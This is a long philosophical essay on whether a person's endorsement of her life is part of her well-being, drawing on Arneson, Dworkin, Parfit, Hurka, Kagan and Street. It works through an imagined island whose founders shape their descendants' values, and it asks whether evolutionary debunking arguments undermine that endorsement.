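Arneson (1999) gives the best-known counterexample in *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction*. Samantha has written an excellent poem but denies that it has any value or improves her life, because she has unreflectively accepted "a shallow and silly aesthetic theory". Arneson thinks the poem makes her life better anyway. People can withhold endorsement for weak or confused reasons, or for no reason at all, and he finds it unreasonable that such a refusal should cancel the value of a real achievement. He grants that Samantha would be better off still if she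 endorsed the poem, which is what the additive view implies.

A defender of the constraint might say that the poem adds something to literature but nothing to Samantha's own life. Arneson thinks that if two lives differed only in that one contained excellent poetry, most people would judge that life better for the person living it, even if she did not endorse the poetry. He suggests that the constraint seems attractive because people usually get more out of things whose value they recognize, and it is easy to mistake this psychological fact for the claim that unrecognized goods are worth nothing to them.

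Not everyone will share Arneson's verdict on the two lives. If Samantha threw the poem in a drawer and never thought of it again, she may not have been better off than a woman who wrote nothing. His general point about bad reasons is harder to answer, because it applies whatever we think of poetry. For example, a person could dismiss her friendships because of a horoscope.

*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* proposes a weaker condition that avoids the problem of bad reasons. An objective good contributes to a person's well-being unless she would rationally reject it on reflection. Samantha would give up her silly theory if she reflected on it, so her poem would count. The drawback is that a person's actual attitude no longer determines whether something benefits her. On this account, someone who has never thought about her friendships still benefits from them,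 although she does not endorse them.

Arneson's second version of the case is harder for this proposal. Samantha deeply loves someone who loves her back, but she also accepts a Stoic philosophy on which emotional attachments make a life worse. She neither endorses nor wants the relationship, and she is similarly detached from every other valuable thing in her life. She is not unhappy, because she gets plenty of satisfaction from other sources. Arneson finds it deeply implausible that the love has no value at all for her. Stoicism is a serious philosophy, and she might well still accept it after long reflection.

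This Samantha resembles Dworkin's misanthrope, since both think the love they receive is worthless. Yet many readers will agree with Dworkin about the misanthrope and with Arneson about Samantha. A likely reason is that Samantha loves the other person back, whereas the misanthrope only receives love. On Hawkins's broad account, loving someone could itself be a positive response to the relationship, even in a person who disapproves of loving. If that explains the two verdicts, what matters is whether people are emotionally engaged with the good things in their lives, and reflective approval is not necessary.

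Arneson's own theory still gives approval a role. He counts autonomy among the things that are good for people and defines it as pursuing and achieving goals that one has adopted after reflective scrutiny. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* objects that this brings endorsement back into a theory that was supposed to reject it. The objection shows that one good on Arneson's list requires something like endorsement, not that all of them do. He can still say that Samantha's poem benefits her, while admitting that she would have more autonomy if she endorsed what she was doing.

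### Changing one's mind

Wilkinson argues that no interpretation of the constraint gives sensible verdicts when people change their minds about what they endorse. The boy at the piano is one example. Wilkinson also mentions Parfit's example of poets who become worse judges of their own work over time. A poet might rightly value his poems at thirty and despise them at seventy. Whether the constraint allows the lessons and the poems to have value depends on when a person must endorse them.

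| When the person must endorse it | Lessons the boy hated and the man values | Poems the poet valued at thirty and despises at seventy |
|---|---|---|
| At the time | No value | Value |
| At the end | Value | No value |
| At any time | Value | Value |
| Throughout | No value | No value |

Counting endorsement at any time gives the most plausible verdicts on these two cases, but it fails elsewhere. Suppose a monk embraces monastic life at twenty and loses his faith at twenty-five, but his abbot keeps him locked in until he is seventy. He endorsed the life once, so his forty-five years of captivity would meet the condition. This interpretation would also permit much coercion, because the founders could force people into the choir and hope that they would come to approve. Dworkin accepts that later approval can vindicate a forced benefit, but only if the approval is genuine, a limit that *Liberalism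 and Paternalism* (2009) criticizes as arbitrary.

Dworkin does not consistently favor either earlier or later attitudes. He counts the man's later view of his piano lessons, but in *Life's Dominion* (1993) he argues that the convictions a person held before developing dementia should take precedence over what she wants afterwards. He could say that we should count the attitude a person holds when she is better placed to judge, but he would then have to explain what makes her better placed. If the explanation is that she is better at recognizing what has value, the constraint becomes less of an independent test, because we would accept people's rejection of a good only when we already thought they were likely to be right.

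Hawkins's version avoids much of this trouble because it concerns what is good for a person at a particular time. Its implications in all three cases are reasonable. The poems were good for the poet at thirty but may no longer be at seventy. Monastic life stopped being good for the monk when he lost his faith. The piano lessons were not good in themselves for the boy, but they were a means to the playing he values as a man.

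But Dworkin can't simply adopt this solution. Hawkins evaluates a life by adding up the goods in it and gives less weight to its overall shape than many philosophers do. Dworkin's ethical integrity concerns whether a life is appropriate in its central features. If Ruth loved her work at thirty and decides at seventy that she gave her life to the wrong thing, we can count the good years as good, but we still have to decide whether her life as a whole had integrity. Wilkinson's objection is therefore much stronger against a constraint on whole lives than against one on particular goods at particular times.

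### From good lives to a good future

Even with a correct theory of what makes a person's life go well, the founders would need a further premise to determine whether the island has a good future.

One possibility is that the value of a future depends on the welfare of the people who live in it. In that case, if endorsement is part of welfare, it is also part of what makes the future good. Suppose that the island has 2,000 adults, that singing is worth 10 units to each of them as before, and that we add up the benefits. On Dworkin's view, the choirs contribute 19,000 units to the island's future if 95% of the adults endorse singing, and nothing if nobody does. On the additive view, the choirs would contribute 20,000 units even if everyone thought singing worthless.

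Someone who accepts the premise could add benefits up, care about average welfare, or give priority to the people who are worst off. Whichever method we choose, the founders' survey does not quite fit Dworkin's constraint, because the survey covers the way of life as a whole and the constraint applies to each component. An islander who approves of the whole may still think the choirs are pointless.

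Counting only welfare also leaves out some of what people endorse. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. If the stranger recovers and Parfit never hears of it, it is implausible that Parfit's own life has gone better. Likewise, the beekeeper's brother may admire how the island treats families he will never meet, but their good treatment does not obviously improve his life. His approval of the society would then add little or nothing to the value of its future, although the families' approval of their own lives might add a lot.

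A critic can reject the premise by saying that other things matter besides welfare. Many people would prefer a future in which everyone had a fair chance of holding office to one in which a few families inherited every post, even if people's lives went equally well in both. This criticism makes endorsement less important, but endorsement still matters if welfare counts for something and endorsement contributes to it. Even Arneson does not deny that it contributes, since he thinks Samantha would be better off if she endorsed her poem.

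The other candidate concerns legitimacy, a government's right to make people obey its rules. According to *Justice and human good*, many recent theories of justice hold that a state is legitimate only if it never forces people to live by principles or values they could reasonably reject. Clayton describes political liberals as thinking that free and equal people with different convictions should be able to endorse political principles and the justification for them. On this approach, what people think of their society matters even if it has no effect on how well their lives go. So the beekeeper's complaint that the island is unjust to people who cannot sing counts directly, even though she loves her own life.

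But these theories are about what people *could* accept or reasonably reject, while a survey measures what they do accept. A just society might be unpopular with people who want unreasonable privileges. And 95% approval on the Engineered island would not show that the founders' rules were legitimate. Political liberals ask whether people with different convictions could all endorse the rules, but the founders raised their descendants to share the same convictions.

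Even if the rules are legitimate, it doesn't follow that legitimacy makes a future better. Someone could think that life under a government with no right to rule might still be excellent. Simmons would object earlier in the argument, because he thinks that even an informed and freely formed endorsement of the island is not an act of consent, so it would not give the government a right to obedience.

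Philosophers also disagree about whether politics should rest on a theory of good lives. Dworkin thinks it should. Clayton (2014), in *Liberal Equality*, raises a concern associated with Rawls, that basing political morality on an account of living well threatens citizens' political autonomy. A follower of Rawls could agree with Dworkin about the misanthrope and still refuse to base the island's constitution on the endorsement constraint, because some islanders will reasonably believe, as Arneson does, that things a person does not value can improve that person's life.

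## Hybrid views: objective merit and endorsement combined

The example of the man who counts blades of grass suggests that a life isn't good just because someone approves of it, and the example of Samia, who gets nothing from her writing but her pay, suggests that worthwhile activity isn't enough either. Someone who finds both examples convincing can accept a hybrid view, on which a person's good depends both on the merit of what her life contains and on her attitude towards it. Woodard writes in *Hybrid Theories* that over about thirty years several prominent philosophers have come to see such views as among the most promising theories of well-being. Hybrid views differ on which attitude matters and on how much a good thing is worth to someone who doesn't care for it.

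### Parfit's suggestion

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, begins from an argument that has persuaded some hedonists. They imagine someone who has knowledge and is aware of true beauty, but who neither enjoys these states of mind nor wants them to continue. They judge that these states would not be good for her, and conclude that the value must lie in liking and wanting them.

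Parfit replies that the argument assumes a whole is worth only the sum of its parts. A pair of shoes is worth more than twice as much as one shoe. The right shoe is useless without the left, but that doesn't show that all the pair's value is in the left shoe. Knowledge without enjoyment may be worth little, but so may enjoyment without knowledge or anything else worth enjoying. Perhaps what is good for people is to have knowledge, love and an awareness of beauty while strongly wanting these things, and either half alone would have "little or no value". G. E. Moore called a whole whose value differs from the sum of its parts an organic unity.

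Parfit did not commit to this view, although Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, suspects that he found it the most attractive. Heathwood also doubts that hybrid theories fully capture Railton's thought that a person's good must appeal to that person. These theories do ensure that a person's life is very good only if she cares about what is in it. But they also imply that the contented grass counter's life is going badly, even if nothing in his own outlook supports that judgment.

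### Kagan on enjoying the good

Kagan's *Well-being as enjoying the good* (2009) explores a theory in which the attitude that matters is enjoyment. As Hurka's *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (2019) explains, objective goods on their own do nothing to make a person well off in this theory, and enjoying things that aren't objectively good helps at best a little. Kagan distinguishes how well off someone is from how good her life is, so Samantha's poem could improve her life without making her any better off. Arneson would reject this compromise because he thinks the poem benefits Samantha herself.

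A person can have a pleasure and an objective good at the same time without enjoying the good, as when she eats chocolate while reading a poem that bores her. Kagan's theory requires her to take pleasure in the poem, and Hurka thinks it plausible to add that the poem must cause the pleasure. Hurka also holds that she must enjoy it for the right reason. A man who is pleased to be reading poetry only because it will impress a woman he hopes to sleep with fails this condition, as does an islander who likes the choirs only because singers get the best houses.

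Hurka concludes that hybrid theories are less subjective than they seem. They require pleasure that fits the poem, so pleasure from the chocolate isn't enough, and whether a pleasure fits doesn't depend on what the reader thinks of it. Painful attitudes can also be fitting, such as shame at one's own malicious desire. Hurka sees no good reason why fitting pleasure should create extra value when fitting shame does not, so he prefers a theory that values both.

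This is a problem for anyone who thinks that approval in particular makes lives better. Suppose an islander has wasted ten years and rightly regrets it. On Hurka's preferred theory, her regret is a better response than contentment, although the wasted years remain a loss. A defender of Kagan could reply that his theory is about being well off, and that shame and regret don't make anyone well off. Hurka can agree that shame is unpleasant, but he would count the unpleasantness separately, as he counts the pleasure of eating chocolate.

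### Olsaretti on endorsement and force

Serena Olsaretti's account requires endorsement, whereas Kagan's requires enjoyment. As Intropi (2025) explains in *Hybrid wellbeing and the value of freedom*, Olsaretti holds that a person must both attain something objectively valuable and endorse it. Swimming in a lake, for example, adds to someone's well-being only if she endorses the swim. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Intropi understands endorsement as wholehearted engagement. Ruth may enjoy singing but thinks it a waste of time, so she could meet Kagan's condition but probably not Olsaretti's.

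Olsaretti uses the account to defend Amartya Sen's view that justice should be concerned with people's effective freedom to achieve valuable things, not just with what they achieve. She argues that people are unlikely to endorse what others force them to do. They are more likely to endorse good activities, and so to benefit from them, if they are free to decline them.

Intropi illustrates this with a flight attendant who exercises three times a week because the airline will take her off flights if she gains weight. Without the rule she might exercise only twice a week, but she would do it wholeheartedly and for her own well-being. On the hybrid account, she may benefit less from the three sessions than she would from the two.

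The argument relies on an empirical claim about how people react to force, and Olsaretti accepts that there are exceptions. People may well still endorse being well nourished even if someone forces them to eat. Intropi notes that Raz goes further and holds that meeting a biological need benefits a person whether or not she endorses it. That seems right about food, but it means endorsement is not necessary for every good. The argument also does not rule out founders making people willing without forcing them.

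### Four ways to combine merit and endorsement

Parfit's phrase "little or no value" covers two different claims. According to *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism*, Hurka distinguishes a strong version of the endorsement constraint, on which an unendorsed activity has no value, from a weak version, on which it has less value than it could have. He argues that only the strong version supports state neutrality between ways of life, and that this version is implausible when tested on particular cases. If an activity keeps some of its value without endorsement, a government might still improve people's lives by pressing them into better activities that they don't endorse.

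Some simple arithmetic shows how much the choice matters. Let *g* be the merit of a life, from 0 to 10, and *e* the degree to which the person living it endorses it, from 0 to 1. The following rules are invented for illustration, and none of these philosophers proposes them:

- Bonus: g + 2e
- Joint: g × e
- Gate: g if e reaches a threshold, otherwise 0
- Weak joint: g × (0.5 + 0.5e)

The joint and gate rules are strong versions, since a life without endorsement scores zero under either. The gate resembles Dworkin's constitutive view, except that he applies his test to each component of a life. The bonus and weak joint rules are weak versions. The table compares three lives: a fine life and a drab life, each barely endorsed by the person living it, and a drab life that is fully endorsed. The gate's threshold is 0.5.

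| Rule | Fine life (g = 8), e = 0.2 | Drab life (g = 2), e = 0.2 | Drab life (g = 2), e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 8.4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Joint | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weak joint | 4.8 | 1.2 | 2 |

If the person living the fine life doesn't endorse it at all, it scores 8 on the bonus rule, compared with 10 if they fully endorsed it. On the weak joint rule it scores 4, half its score with full endorsement. On the joint and gate rules it scores 0, no better than a life with no merit, and even at e = 0.2 it is worse than a drab life that someone loves.

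Hurka's main example against strong versions is an imaginary Picasso who paints only for money and would count blades of grass instead if that paid better. Hurka gives him plenty of other pleasures, so that we don't judge his life worse for being joyless. On the joint rule, his painting adds nothing to the value of his life, and neither would counting grass. But Hurka thinks his life is considerably better than a grass counter's.

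Kagan distinguishes having a better life from being better off, so he can accept that this Picasso has the better life and still deny that he is better off. Whether the example succeeds therefore depends partly on whether we are judging the painter's well-being or admiring his paintings. But a future could be better because it contains better lives, even if nobody in it were better off, so someone comparing whole futures would still have a reason to take the paintings into account.

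The bonus rule gives Picasso credit for his painting, but it adds 2 points for endorsing anything, so the grass counter gains as much from endorsing his life as a great scientist gains from endorsing hers. It also leaves out Parfit's idea that the value depends on the combination. Raising e from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.2 to both the fine life and the drab one under the bonus rule, but under the joint rule it adds 0.8 to the fine life and 0.2 to the drab one.

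The weak joint rule, 0.5g + 0.5ge, avoids both faults. Half of a life's merit counts whatever the person thinks, and the other half counts only as far as she endorses it. This fits most of the examples better than the other rules. But Samia's writing still counts for half its merit even though it leaves her depressed and drained, which Hawkins would find hard to believe. The choice of a half is also arbitrary.

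This hybrid view also assigns no value to simple pleasures that have no further merit. Hurka borrows an objection from Hooker's *The Elements of Well-Being* (2015): some extra chocolate surely makes a person's life at least a little better. The easiest remedy is to count pleasure as a separate good, as Hurka suggests.

Hurka even doubts that the combination is needed. He imagines Aristotle taking pleasure in what he thought was knowledge of the laws of motion, though his beliefs about them were largely false. The pleasure was a fitting response to knowledge, and Hurka thinks it was significantly good even though Aristotle lacked that knowledge. If fitting attitudes and the things they fit each have value on their own, the sum of the two may account for all the value that hybrid theorists attribute to the whole. A version of the bonus rule might then be correct after all, as long as the bonus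 went only to attitudes that fit their objects, so that the grass counter got none for his enthusiasm.

### Conditional objectivism

All four rules count both indifference and hostility as e = 0, but the difference between them seems to matter. Intropi reports that Clarke, another philosopher of well-being, thinks endorsement adds to a person's welfare and aversion subtracts from it, although people can often benefit from things they don't endorse.

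The conditional objectivism of *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* is built around this difference. It distinguishes four attitudes that someone might have towards an objective good such as friendship:

- Active endorsement: on reflection she sees its value and wants it.
- Passive endorsement: she sees its value but doesn't particularly want it, perhaps out of inertia.
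- Neutrality: she expects neither much benefit nor much harm from it, and doesn't mind whether she has it.
- Rejection: on reflection she judges that it has no value for her.

The good benefits her in the first three cases. In the fourth, it benefits her unless she would still reject it if she were free of ignorance, distorted thinking and unexamined prejudice. So indifference takes nothing away from the merit of a fine life, which is lost only if people would reject that life even if they were free of these faults.

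*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* illustrates the condition with a state that disadvantages people who don't live in a nuclear family, on the grounds that close relationships are objectively good. Someone might know the alternatives well and still conclude, after sincere reflection, that this kind of family life has no significance for her. The state can't then justify its policy to her just by pointing out that close relationships are good.

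This requires a standard for when a rejection is rational. The proposed standard is procedural: a person's rejection is rational if she is well informed and thinking clearly, whether or not her reasons are correct. If her reasons had to be correct, the list of objective goods would override her judgment again. But the article departs from this standard when it discusses Arneson's second Samantha, who rejects love because she accepts Stoicism. It dismisses her rejection as irrational because her philosophy is mistaken. A well-informed Stoic who has thought hard about attachment meets the procedural standard even if Stoicism is false. So if the standard is procedural, Samantha's love does not benefit her, which is the verdict Arneson found deeply implausible. If a mistaken philosophy is enough to make her rejection irrational, the condition protects only people who reject things for correct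 reasons.

Conditional objectivism also implies that actual endorsement has very little effect on how good a life is. If everyone on the island were indifferent to a life worth 8, but would not reject it on reflection, it would still be worth 8 to each of them. Someone who thinks Ines is better off than an indifferent neighbour would have to add something like the bonus rule.

### Endorsement as both ingredient and evidence

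On hybrid views, an islander's approval can be part of what makes her life good and also evidence that the way of life she approves of has merit.

In *The Status of Well-Being*, Scanlon (1996) does not propose this view, but he explains how each role could work. Suppose someone would want to learn French if she fully understood the benefits of speaking it. Scanlon thinks that her reason to learn it is those benefits, including enjoyment, and not her desire. Her informed desire corresponds to what is good about speaking French but does not make it good, so the desire is at most a sign of that value.

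Nobody can pursue everything worthwhile, so it matters which aims a person has adopted. Scanlon holds that success in an aim makes someone's life better if she has adopted the aim and it is a rational one to have. He denies that people should adopt easy aims just to succeed more often, since ease is not normally a good reason for having an aim.

Scanlon also considers a man who spends years promoting a political movement and then gives it up. The movement's later success would not improve his life if he was right that the cause was not worth pursuing, but Scanlon is inclined to say that it would if he was wrong. The man's change of mind is some evidence about the cause's worth, but it doesn't settle the question.

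Endorsement can play both roles as long as each bears on a different quantity. Suppose a visitor thinks the island's way of life is equally likely to have a merit of 8 or 2, so its expected merit is 5. The Open survey, with its likelihood ratio of 3, raises the probability that the merit is 8 to 0.75, and the expected merit to 6.5. The bonus rule then adds 2 for an islander who fully endorses her life, for a total of 8.5. If the visitor had ignored the survey as evidence of merit, the total would have been 7. She uses the islanders' approval first to estimate *g* and then to supply *e*, so she does not double-count it.

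She would count the survey twice if her first estimate had already relied on it. Suppose she took the figure of 0.75 from a guidebook whose author had read the survey, and then multiplied the odds by 3 again when she read the survey herself. She would arrive at a probability of 0.9, an expected merit of 7.4 and a total of 9.4, although she had no more evidence than before.

A less obvious mistake is to count endorsement twice. If the survey asks islanders how well their lives are going overall, their answers may already include the satisfaction they take in those lives. A visitor who estimated the total from those answers would then be wrong to add 2 points for endorsement. She needs answers about the merit of the way of life alone, or a way to subtract what endorsement contributes.

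Endorsement also stops being evidence of merit once the visitor knows the merit from other sources. If she is already certain that the merit is 8, approval can't raise her estimate to 9, but it still adds its 2 points as part of what makes the lives good. And if endorsement were all that made lives good, there would be no separate merit for it to be evidence of.

Approval can even count fully as part of what makes a future good while providing almost no evidence that the future is good. The Open islander who is glad she grew up there because she is thinking of her husband may endorse her life as completely as anyone, and she then gets her 2 points under the bonus rule. But the visitor learns very little from her gladness about whether the island is a good place to grow up.

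## Does debunking reach endorsement that is part of the good?

On the evidential view, the founders' manual deprives the survey of its value as evidence, because the islanders would have approved of their way of life whether or not it was good. The manual's effect is less clear if their approval is also part of what makes their lives good. Their approval might still count then, just as a vote cast for a foolish reason still counts.

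Kahane thinks that people who debunk beliefs about value usually overlook that their arguments work only if objectivism about value is true. Anti-objectivists hold that our ultimate concerns are the source of value and don't have to match any independent facts about it. If they are right, it makes no sense to object that these concerns came from a process that didn't track such facts.

Kahane points out an odd consequence of this. Joshua Greene and Peter Singer argue that evolution explains away some common intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism, such as the intuition that it is wrong to push one person in front of a trolley to save five. Bernard Williams opposed utilitarianism but also rejected objectivism, so their argument gave him no reason to give up those intuitions. Someone who converted to objectivism might have to give them up, although she had learned nothing new about trolleys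 or evolution. Similarly, an Engineered islander who thinks that her deepest concerns make things valuable could read the manual and still go to choir practice as usual.

### Street's dilemma for realists

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) uses this immunity to argue against realism about value. She starts by claiming that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Creatures who saw the survival of their young as something to prevent would have left few descendants. If we had evolved more as lions did, men might often feel that the situation called for killing another man's children.

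Realists have to explain how this influence is related to the independent truths they believe in. Suppose they say there is no relation. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. Likewise, most of our judgments about value would probably be wrong. Reflection wouldn't correct them, because we can only assess some of our values by relying on others, which the same forces also influenced.

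Realists could instead say that our ancestors survived because they could grasp truths about value. Street calls this the tracking account, treats it as a scientific hypothesis, and thinks another hypothesis is better. On that hypothesis, valuing certain things led our ancestors to respond to their circumstances in ways that helped them reproduce, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. This explains why people value what they do without assuming any independent truths about value. Street also finds it clearer and more informative than the tracking account.

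Antirealists can accept whatever scientists discover about the causes of our values, because they think value depends on the attitudes we have, "however we originally came to have them". In Street's illustrative version, a person has a reason to do something if her judgment that she has it would survive scrutiny in light of her other values. She can therefore be mistaken about her reasons. An islander might admire the compulsory choirs but also believe that nobody should have to spend their evenings on something they do badly, and on reflection she might have to give up the admiration. But if the founders shaped all her values to fit together, scrutiny would reveal few such conflicts.

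Street says her dilemma arises for any cause, Darwinian or not, that influences our values extensively enough, as long as the best explanation of that influence doesn't mention independent truths about value. The Engineered nurseries seem to meet both conditions. An antirealist visitor can't dismiss the islanders' values just because they came from a process that wasn't tracking independent truths, since on her view her own values came from such a process too.

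Antirealism may be less secure than this suggests. Tropman (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments: Moral Realism, Constructivism, and Explaining Moral Knowledge*, concludes that these arguments reveal no advantage for constructivism, a form of antirealism that includes the view Street describes, and that constructivists may have more difficulty than realists in explaining how our moral beliefs amount to knowledge. The difficulty might be that if what is good for an islander depends on which of her values would survive scrutiny, she could be badly wrong about which ones would.

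Berker (2014) argues in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* that Street's work combines two largely independent arguments. One relies on evolution, and he thinks realists can answer it fairly easily. The other raises the old problem of how to justify relying on our most basic faculties without already relying on them. Berker thinks evolution adds little to this problem and that the problem threatens Street's own view as much as it threatens realism. If he and Tropman are right, someone who holds a constitutive view of endorsement shouldn't become an antirealist just to escape debunking.

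### Two ways for value to depend on attitudes

The claim that the islanders' endorsement is part of their good does not imply that all value depends on the evaluator's attitudes. The claim about the islanders could be an objective truth, as an example of Street's shows. Hitler was morally depraved partly because of his attitudes, and he would not have been if he had valued peace and human rights. But realists think that, given what he did value, he was depraved whatever he or anyone else thought about it. In the same way, Ines's life might be better because she endorses it, even if everyone on the island, including Ines, believed that endorsement makes no difference to how well a life goes.

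Berker raises a similar issue about preference utilitarianism, the theory that people ought to do whatever best serves everyone's preferences. This theory makes what people ought to do depend on attitudes, but a realist can still accept it, because she can say that preferences matter whether or not anyone cares about serving them. An antirealist of the kind Berker takes Street to be must say that preferences matter because of someone's attitudes, that this fact also holds because of someone's attitudes, and so on without end. Berker doubts that anyone but Street has defended such a strong view without denying that there are any truths about value.

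Street's classification is not entirely clear on this point. She discusses Railton's account, on which a person's good is roughly what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. Suppose a long life is good for Ann on this account until her attitudes change so much that she would no longer want to want one, even with full information. Street calls the account antirealist because Ann can change what is good for her by changing her attitudes. Someone might object that Railton's formula itself doesn't depend on Ann's attitudes. Street replies that if facts about value just are facts about attitudes, they cannot be independent of attitudes. That may justify her label, but it doesn't settle whether the formula would still be true if nobody cared about it.

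If all value depends on the evaluator's attitudes, future people's endorsement matters only if those attitudes give it weight. Suppose one founder cares only about excellent choral singing and would still care only about that after scrutinizing his values. By his evaluation, his descendants' approval improves the future only if it helps keep them in the choir. Another founder cares whether her descendants approve of their lives, so their approval may add a great deal by hers. On this view, neither founder has overlooked a fact about the value of approval that is independent of their attitudes.

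Street's discussion of the word "good" helps explain why changing people's approval need not change the value of what they approve of. Suppose speakers use the word for whatever their own actual attitudes pick out. Founders who love singing can then truly say that singing would still be good even if they trained their descendants to prefer silence. The descendants can also truly say, in their own sense of the word, that silence is good. Street thinks the two communities would be talking past each other.

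If endorsement is objectively an ingredient of the islanders' good, it counts whatever the founders care about. Kahane's assumption now holds, because there is an independent truth that people's beliefs about value can get wrong. Debunking still doesn't remove endorsement's contribution, but now the reason is that endorsement makes a life better by being part of it, whether or not the endorsement is justified. Suppose the visitor uses the bonus rule to evaluate the life of an Engineered islander who fully endorses it. Once she reads the manual, her estimate of the life's merit goes back to 5, but the islander still gets 2 points for endorsement, for a total of 7.

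This is true even if endorsing singing involves believing that it is worthwhile, as it does for Dworkin. A debunking argument could show that the islander isn't justified in her conviction, but she would still have it. The loss of justification would affect how well her life was going only if Dworkin required the conviction to be justified.

### Four beliefs that debunking can still reach

Even if endorsement is part of the good, debunking can undermine the factual beliefs it rests on. For example, an islander might approve of communal farming because her teachers told her that farmers on the mainland go hungry. Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, distinguishes two ways to discredit a belief by its origin. We can know that a source is misleading because we already know the truth about its subject. We know that tinted glasses distort colours,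 for instance, because we know what colours things are. Or we can see that the source has no connection with the truth, whatever the truth is. If a man estimates the number of fish in the oceans by assuming it equals the US trade deficit, we can dismiss his answer without knowing how many fish there are.

A visitor who knows the mainland can discredit the lesson from what she has seen there. An islander who has never left can't do that, but she may learn that the founders chose the lesson only because it made children approve of the farms. Either discovery could remove the islander's justification for her belief about the mainland. The belief might still be true, and Shafer-Landau notes that even a belief produced by brainwashing can be plausible if there is independent evidence for it.

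Subjectivists who count only fully informed attitudes need to know whether the islander would still approve of the farms if she knew the facts. How she acquired her beliefs doesn't answer that. In *On Debunking V*, Sommers (2009) imagines Jill, a subjectivist who thinks incest is wrong even between consenting siblings who will have no children. She discounts this intuition after reading that the disgust behind it evolved to prevent genetic disorders. Kahane replied in a comment on the post that if Jill's disgust involved a false belief about genetic risk, it would be unjustified by subjectivist standards whatever its origin, but he doubted that she had such a belief. Similarly, an islander who loves singing for its own sake may not be making any factual mistake.

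A visitor can also be wrong about whether people endorse their lives. Even if endorsement were the only thing that made a life good, a survey would only be evidence of endorsement. Suppose the nurseries trained children in what to tell visitors, so that 98% of the adults who endorse their lives say they do, and 90% of those who don't say the same. If the visitor starts with even odds that a particular islander endorses her life, a favourable answer raises the probability only to about 52%. Learning about the training therefore removes most of the visitor's reason to think that the islanders endorse their lives. But if Ines does endorse her life, she gets the full benefit of doing so, however little the visitor can learn from her answers.

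Unreliable answers are a particularly serious problem on a constitutive view, because part of what the visitor wants to know is the attitude itself. The clinic's X-rays won't help much, since they show the islanders' health and not what they think of their lives. The visitor could look for other signs, such as whether people sing when nobody is listening. The islanders may need to be careful about their own answers too, if their teachers taught them to describe resignation as contentment.

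Even if the visitor has established that people mean what they say, she might still be wrong to think their endorsement is genuine. Constitutive views often require endorsement to be reflective or wholehearted, or to be the person's own in some further sense. Suppose every Engineered islander spends a week alone in a hut at sixteen, considering a list of objections to island life. They all leave convinced they have made up their own minds. But the founders tested the list on earlier children and kept only the objections they could easily answer.

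An islander who finds this out loses her main reason to think she has examined her way of life properly, and she may also have evidence that she hasn't. But she may still approve of it, and a neighbour who thought of harder objections in the hut may have examined it properly. Whether someone has examined her way of life properly is a question of fact, like whether mainlanders go hungry or whether Ines likes her life. People can be wrong about these facts even if there are no objective truths about value, so debunking beliefs about them doesn't require Kahane's assumption.

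That assumption does matter if the target is the visitor's own conviction that endorsement makes lives better. The philosopher Roger Crisp, whom Kahane quotes, recommends asking whether an intuition is a product of one's upbringing or was adopted on society's authority. A visitor from a country that prizes making up one's own mind might have to answer yes to both questions about her conviction. Kahane also thinks that many of our beliefs about well-being, including the belief that pleasure is good, are obvious targets for evolutionary debunking. The belief that endorsement is good for people could well be another.

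Reasoning impartially from such a belief does not restore its justification. Kahane imagines someone who devotes himself to counting the blades of grass in his backyard. A critic tells him that his backyard isn't special, so if he should count any grass, he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting some of the grass is pointless, so is counting all of it. Likewise, if the visitor has no justification for thinking that endorsing her own life makes it better, she doesn't gain one by extending the thought to the islanders and their descendants.

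If this argument succeeds, the visitor is no longer justified in treating endorsement as part of the good and adding 2 points for it, although the points might still belong in the total. The argument also would not show that only objective merit counts, since beliefs about objective merit may be open to debunking too. As Kahane reports, Crisp suggests that we value accomplishment apart from pleasure only because early societies that did so were more successful. That would cast doubt on Arneson's confidence that Samantha's poem makes her life better.

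Kahane thinks that if debunking arguments work at all, they will undermine a great many of our beliefs about value. A critic also needs evidence about where the visitor's conviction came from. Pointing out that her values might be mistaken even though they are coherent isn't enough. Vavova argues that someone could raise that worry about beliefs on any subject, whatever their origins.

An antirealist visitor can reply that her concern for endorsement doesn't have to track anything. If it survives scrutiny in light of her other values, it gives the islanders' endorsement weight in her evaluation. But her belief in antirealism also has a causal history. Street considers the objection that antirealists must rely on values shaped by evolution when they work out how value depends on attitudes. She replies that an alien with entirely different values could reach the same theory. But Berker reads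 her theory as itself a truth about value that depends on attitudes. On that reading, it isn't obvious why an alien with different attitudes would reach it.

### Debunking and disqualification

Suppose that an Engineered islander has no relevant false beliefs, reports her feelings accurately and has reflected carefully on her life. Someone might still think that her endorsement contributes less to her good than an Open islander's does, just because the founders manufactured it. Debunking can't establish this, because it attacks only the justification of beliefs. Disqualifying an attitude is a different objection, which says that because of how the attitude arose, it doesn't count towards the person's good. Similarly, an election official can throw out a bought vote without claiming that the voter chose the wrong candidate or marked the ballot by mistake.

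Someone who holds a constitutive view can therefore discount what the islander's endorsement adds only by disqualifying that endorsement, wholly or in part. When the visitor read the manual, the islander kept her 2 points under the bonus rule, for a total of 7. Disqualifying her endorsement entirely would remove those points and leave a total of 5.

The two also differ in what could reverse them. Good independent evidence that island life is excellent could restore the islander's justification for believing that it is. The same evidence wouldn't restore a disqualified endorsement, because the objection was never that she approved of the wrong thing. But the manual alone can't disqualify her endorsement, since it shows only how her approval arose. A critic must also explain why approval that arose this way should not count.

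Sommers thinks even subjectivists can care about the origins of their attitudes. He imagines Jack, who believes there is no fact of the matter about whether a painting is beautiful. Jack admires a landscape, then learns that the painter used hidden phallic symbols to trigger his appreciation. He may decide that such tricks should not affect his judgment of a painting, and discount his admiration. He may also find that he no longer admires the landscape.

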